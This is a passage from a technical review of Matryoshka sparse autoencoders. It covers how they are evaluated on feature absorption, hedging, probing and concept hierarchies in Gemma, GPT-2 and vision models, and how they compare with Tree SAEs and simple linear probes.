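The December post also tested each prefix against a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. A longer prefix contains all the latents of a shorter one, so it should do at least as well. However, the scores sometimes fell as the prefix grew. The researchers suspected that their method was selecting the wrong latents. The 2025 paper tested only full Matryoshka SAEs on probing, so this drop could not appear in its results.

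Neither publication isolates the change that improved the result. The layer may have mattered, since the first release of *SAEBench* found that greater width hurt probing at layer 5 of the same model but had mixed effects in later layers. Chance may have mattered too. According to the audit, a single run can reliably rank two SAEs on the one-latent test only if they differ by at least about 3.5 percentage points, and *SAEBench* describes most designs' scores as falling within a narrow range.

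The absorption result was much more consistent. BatchTopK absorbed about ten times as much as the Matryoshka SAE both times, even though the metric, layer and width differed. The December post used an earlier form of the metric, which required a single latent to account for at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction.

### Interpretability and width

Bussmann and colleagues also tested how interpretable the latents were. The language model GPT-4o mini described each of 1,000 latents based on texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Matryoshka latents scored about the same as BatchTopK latents. In the December experiment, latents in the short prefixes had scored slightly higher than those of comparable BatchTopK SAEs, and later latents had scored slightly lower, but all averages were between 0.84 and 0.88.

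This test is poorly suited to finding absorption. A "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short" will still fire somewhere in most passages with several S words, so the description "starts with S" predicts its behaviour well.

Width made a larger difference. As the researchers increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 16,000 and 65,000, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. If this holds beyond these tests, researchers would no longer have to choose, as they do with standard SAEs, between a narrow SAE with intact general latents and a wide one with more detail.

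### Costs and null results

Nested training reduces reconstruction accuracy and increases training time. Bussmann and colleagues tested several changes to the design in shorter runs of 200 million tokens.

- **More weight on the full SAE.** With three prefixes, they gave half the total weight to the full reconstruction instead of a third. Gemma's predictions then suffered no more than with BatchTopK, but absorption and SCR got worse.
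- **Fewer or more prefixes.** Three prefixes preserved the model's predictions better than five but allowed more absorption. Ten reduced absorption slightly further, at a large cost to predictions and interpretability scores.
- **Separate training of each group.** The researchers stopped the losses of longer prefixes from changing the earlier latents. Absorption improved at low L0s, but the model's predictions, sparse probing and SCR got worse.

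These variations suggest a trade-off that the designer can adjust but not eliminate. The evidence is firmer for absorption and reconstruction than for SCR. The audit trained Matryoshka SAEs with different numbers of prefixes, using three random starts for each number. The number of prefixes that scored best on SCR with five or ten latents removed varied with the random start.

Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage on models that play chess and Othello. Researchers use these models because they know many of the relevant features in advance, such as which piece stands on which square. The tests measured how well latents matched such features and how well they could reconstruct the board. Up to an L0 of about 150, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs, and above it they did slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues pointed out that 150 active latents is a lot for a chess model with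 512 dimensions. That may explain why Matryoshka SAEs did worse at high L0s, but not why they had no advantage at low ones.

### The SAEBench comparison

*SAEBench* included Matryoshka SAEs in a comparison of more than 200 SAEs, covering seven designs, three widths and L0s from about 20 to 1,000, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. At the largest width on Gemma, and at L0s from 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best or close to best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, sparse probing and RAVEL. RAVEL measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still give the city's language as French.

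Matryoshka SAEs trailed on reconstruction, ranking fifth of the seven designs at L0s below 100. Above an L0 of 200, they often had no advantage on the other metrics either. Their gains were clearest at 65,000 latents and could shrink or vanish at smaller widths. On Pythia-160M, they had no advantage on SCR. *SAEBench* attributes this to the small model's poorer handling of concepts such as professions, which would make the test less meaningful.

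An absorption score can mislead. In the first release, ReLU SAEs appeared to absorb less than newer designs, but in the final version, after the researchers improved the training method, ReLU SAEs absorbed the most. The researchers concluded that the earlier SAEs had scored low because they had many dead latents, which never fire. An SAE can therefore score well on absorption because it has failed to learn the specific latents that would do the absorbing. This is unlikely to explain the Matryoshka result, because those SAEs lost little reconstruction quality.

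*SAEBench* is not an independent replication. Adam Karvonen, who co-led it, and Neel Nanda are also two of the 2025 Matryoshka paper's four authors. The Matryoshka paper took most of its tests and the SAEs it used for comparison from *SAEBench*. Both papers also draw their main results from the same layer of the same model, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from either one.

### What a spelling test can't settle

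The evidence that nested training reduces absorption comes mainly from first-letter tests, as Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge in the final version of their paper. First letters are probably an easy case for a Matryoshka SAE. There are only 26, most are common, and the shortest prefix has room for 2,048 latents, so the first-letter latents can easily come early. The latents for particular words can come much later, after several more cut-offs. Absorption is more likely to persist where a parent feature is itself rare or specific, because its latent may then fall between the same two cut-offs as its children's. The first-letter test doesn't measure such pairs.

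Standard SAEs show more absorption at a lower L0, so there is more to fix in a comparison at an L0 of 40 than in one at 320. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that the same kind of SAE can look flat or hierarchical depending on its L0, and recommends stating the L0 with any claim about structure.

The absorption rate of 0.05 that the developers reported applies only to spelling at one layer of one Gemma model. Their published tests on Gemma did not measure absorption in other hierarchies, such as the families of concepts in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*.

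## Later tests and use by other researchers

### Measuring hedging in language models

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also looked for hedging in language models, where nobody knows the true features. Hedging is the mixing of related features in narrow SAEs. Their test in *Feature Hedging* adds new latents to a trained SAE. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, it should lose that part when a new latent takes over the feature.

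They start with two copies of an SAE that has $L$ latents. They add 64 randomly initialised latents to one copy and train both on the same further 250 million tokens. For each original latent $i$, they take the difference $\delta_i$ between its decoder directions in the two copies. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\|P_{new}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{rand}\,\delta_i\|\right),$$

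where $P_{new}$ projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder columns and $P_{rand}$ onto the space spanned by 64 random directions. The subtraction allows for chance overlap, which is not negligible. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of a random change. The researchers used decoder columns because absorption changes the parent's encoder but leaves its decoder column alone.

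They measured SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but stayed above zero at 65,536. Layer and L0 made much less difference. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because that penalty discourages a latent from mixing features that merely tend to occur together.

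In one example, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to fire on links to CSS files, which control the look of web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links but also for others. This resembles a parent latent that had included part of a child latent.

The trend with width is clearer evidence of hedging than the small positive value in the widest SAE. Trained latents point in directions where activations vary a lot, and ordinary changes during training may concentrate there too, so scoring higher than random directions doesn't prove hedging. The value also depends on how many latents the researchers add. It kept rising until they added about 250, so it is useful for comparing SAEs but not as an absolute measure of hedging.

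The result suggests that short prefixes in Matryoshka SAEs may be prone to hedging. The shortest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main SAEs has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was high. However, the published hedging degrees are for L1 and BatchTopK SAEs, and a prefix differs from a separate narrow SAE because longer prefixes also influence its latents during training.

### Giving short prefixes less weight

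Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso had found in toy models that hedging and absorption could partly cancel each other out if shorter prefixes counted for less in the loss. They tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 40 and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full SAE always had a weight of 1, and each shorter prefix had the weight of the next longer one times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives the shortest prefix a weight of about 0.32.

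The researchers trained ten SAEs from different random starts at each setting, each on 500 million tokens. A multiplier of about 0.75 beat both 0 (a standard SAE) and 1 (an ordinary Matryoshka SAE) on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and it still did well on absorption. The researchers also added a new probing task for parts of speech, such as determiners and plural nouns, because absorption and hedging should both do the most harm to very general features, which are parents of many others.

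SCR scores were instead better at higher multipliers. The researchers had expected SCR and TPP to agree, since both measure how well latents separate concepts, and could not explain why they didn't. The later audit of SAEBench's metrics found both tests unreliable, which may explain the disagreement and would make the TPP gain weak evidence too. The gains in sparse probing and splitting are more convincing, and with ten runs per setting they are less likely to be due to chance than gains from a single run. But the researchers identified 0.75 as the best value from the same scores they used to judge it, at one layer of one model, so the best value elsewhere could be different.

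### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used nested training on a much larger scale in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs released in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its largest SAEs have about a million latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the training used "a version of Matryoshka loss" because earlier work found that this reduces absorption.

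The release did not include a new test of those findings. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) evaluated reconstruction, firing frequency and interpretability, but did not evaluate absorption or compare the SAEs with versions trained without nesting. They listed whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the Matryoshka papers, so the release's use of Matryoshka SAEs is not an independent endorsement.

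The technical paper confirms that, as expected from nested training, early latents fired much more often than later ones in SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model, though not in strict order of frequency. McDougall and colleagues used this ordering when they built tools that span several layers. They started each tool from the early latents of the single-layer SAEs, after removing those that repeated a concept already chosen from an earlier layer.

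Google DeepMind also added a penalty on latents that fire often, which may work against very general latents. A strong version of the penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Under that version, a latent for a grammatical category that covers more than 10% of tokens would have to miss some of them, even if no child latent had absorbed its direction. Gaps in such a latent are therefore not necessarily caused by absorption.

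Chanin has also released Matryoshka SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B. They have the same five prefixes as the SAEs in the weighting test, and the two shortest are meant to help users study the most common features. The release notes warn that hedging may have distorted these general latents and that the training settings were not carefully tuned. One early latent, for example, fires on prepositions and similar words, but very noisily.

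### A rival design with an explicit tree

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) tested Matryoshka SAEs against a new design. A Tree SAE arranges its latents in layers and can assign a latent a parent in an earlier layer, so that the child can fire only when its parent does. Its loss adds up the errors of successively larger parts of the SAE, much like the loss of a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method moves unused children to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

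This rule prevents complete absorption between a parent and its assigned child, because the child can fire only when the parent fires. Partial absorption is still possible, and a child can still absorb a feature whose latent is not its assigned parent.

The main comparison used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, with 24,576 latents and L0s from 32 to 80. The Matryoshka and Tree SAEs performed similarly on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than TopK SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, another design meant to capture hierarchies, did worse than TopK on both measures. The Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the Matryoshka SAEs. With about 6,000 latents, the Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than the Matryoshka SAEs, but with about 49,000 the two designs were about the same.

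A separate team found the same advantage over TopK on a different model, which is better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs than another test by their developers, although the team used absorption and splitting metrics from the earlier papers. The comparison between Matryoshka and Tree SAEs is less certain because Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other designs, and SAEBench had found that dead latents can make absorption look lower.

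Low absorption also doesn't guarantee that the latents form a meaningful hierarchy. Researchers often call two latents parent and child if the first is active almost whenever the second is. In one Tree SAE, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was active whenever another latent fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fired only weakly on those words, and the two concepts are unrelated. Cao and colleagues found similar false pairs in a Matryoshka SAE.

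They therefore added a second condition. They trained a linear probe to detect the child's concept and required the decoder columns of both latents to be among the five closest to the probe's direction. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs. Part of this advantage is by design, since Cao and colleagues chose the Tree SAE's loss to satisfy the condition. Still, the false pairs are a reason not to infer a hierarchy from joint activation alone.

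### Concept hierarchies in images

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, published in June 2026, tested six kinds of SAE on images. The researchers trained them on activations from three models: CLIP, which learned from images and captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that accepts images. Each SAE had about 6,100 latents, and they trained each kind from three random starts.

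Two of the six designs are called Matryoshka SAEs. One nests prefixes, as Bussmann and colleagues do. The other, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, nests sparsity levels. The SAE has to reconstruct the input with its 64 strongest latents, then with its 128 strongest, and so on. Results for the second design therefore provide little evidence about nested prefixes.

To find hierarchies in CLIP, the researchers linked two latents when one was active for at least 90% of the other's total activation. They then removed very small groups and latents with too many children.

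| | TopK | Nested prefixes | Nested sparsity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the hierarchy | 2,120 | 1,012 | 3,341 |
| Parents with their groups of children | 225 | 99 | 1,372 |
| Latents at the third level or below | 80 | 2 | 1,147 |
| Variance not reconstructed | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |

The SAE with nested prefixes had a smaller hierarchy than the ordinary TopK SAE, and almost all of it was only two levels deep. Most of its latents were abstract, and children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. Its reconstruction was slightly better than TopK's on CLIP but worse on the other two models.

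The researchers also measured soft, or partial, absorption. For images on which at least one of a parent's children was active, they calculated the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child. The average correlation was positive for every design, but each design had many groups with a negative correlation. They conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce ordinary, or hard, absorption but remain prone to the soft form.

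The first half of that conclusion has little direct support in this experiment. The 90% rule excludes pairs in which the parent often doesn't fire, so the worst cases of hard absorption are left out of the hierarchy. The evidence for soft absorption is more direct, but the linking rule relies on joint activation, so some pairs may be as unrelated as the time and politics latents. Weak activation of the parent may also be correct, since a photograph can give stronger evidence of an egg than of a chicken. The result is still a reason to check how strongly a parent's latent fires, as well as whether it fires.

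### A second meaning of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for almost the opposite problem, in which the SAE represents apples, bananas and pears through a shared "fruit" direction and loses the separate feature for each. In Chanin's sense, the SAE keeps a latent for apples, but the "fruit" latent stops firing on them.

They ask when losing the children is the cheaper solution. Suppose $k$ children are active, and each consists of a shared parent direction of length 1 plus its own direction of length $\alpha$, at right angles to all the others. If every active latent costs $\lambda$, representing the children separately costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

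$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues argue that nested training lowers this threshold. If the first prefix provides the parent, each child's latent only has to add the child's own direction. Firing that latent removes an error of $\alpha^2$, which is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$, or 0.25 here. Under this model, at $\lambda = 0.3$, a standard SAE would represent the children separately, while a Matryoshka SAE would leave them out.

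A Matryoshka SAE could thus reduce absorption in Chanin's sense and still lose more child features. Zhang and colleagues note that the two claims don't conflict, because the earlier tests measured whether a latent fails to activate on cases of its own concept. However, their argument about nesting depends on the first latent pointing along the parent direction, which the loss alone doesn't guarantee.

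Their main results on a real language model come from TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, so these results don't test that argument. Their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They traced this to differences in the sizes of word families and developed another measure that compares how well decoder columns match parent and child directions. On word families they had not used to develop it, this measure gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. Both are in the predicted direction, but the change of measure makes them weaker evidence than a successful first test would have been.

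Zhang and colleagues also rule out hedging too quickly. They treat hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder, and report that the two directions were closely aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But *Feature Hedging* found that hedging changes both directions in much the same way, so they would be closely aligned in a hedged latent too.

Training may not reach the lowest-loss solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 standard SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial data with 256 features, most of it with some parent-child pairs. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the study's strict definition of a merged pair. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about 10 to 28 times as many active latents as active features. Doubling the training time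 in one setting made no meaningful difference, nor did changing the training method. The experiment did not include nested training.

### Comparisons with simple probes

Absorption makes a latent miss cases, so reducing it should make SAEs better at detecting concepts. *Feature Hedging* cites two studies from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than baseline methods both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple linear probes detected concepts better than SAEs did, even when the probes had very few training examples or were tested on data that differed from their training data.

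Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons for such results. Their Gemma experiments compared SAEs only with one another, so they don't show how much of the gap a better-balanced Matryoshka SAE would close. The gain in sparse probing at a multiplier of 0.75 suggests that such an SAE could close some of it.

Even an SAE without absorption would be at a disadvantage against a probe in detecting a chosen concept. The probe learns from labelled examples of that concept, while the SAE learns its latents without those labels. Removing absorption can fill the gaps in a latent that matches the concept, but it can't help if no latent does. An SAE has a clearer advantage when users have no labels or don't yet know what to look for.

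When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues were also more interested in practical uses, such as finding the causes of strange model behaviour, than in new SAE designs. One open problem they set for users of Gemma Scope 2 is to find practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.
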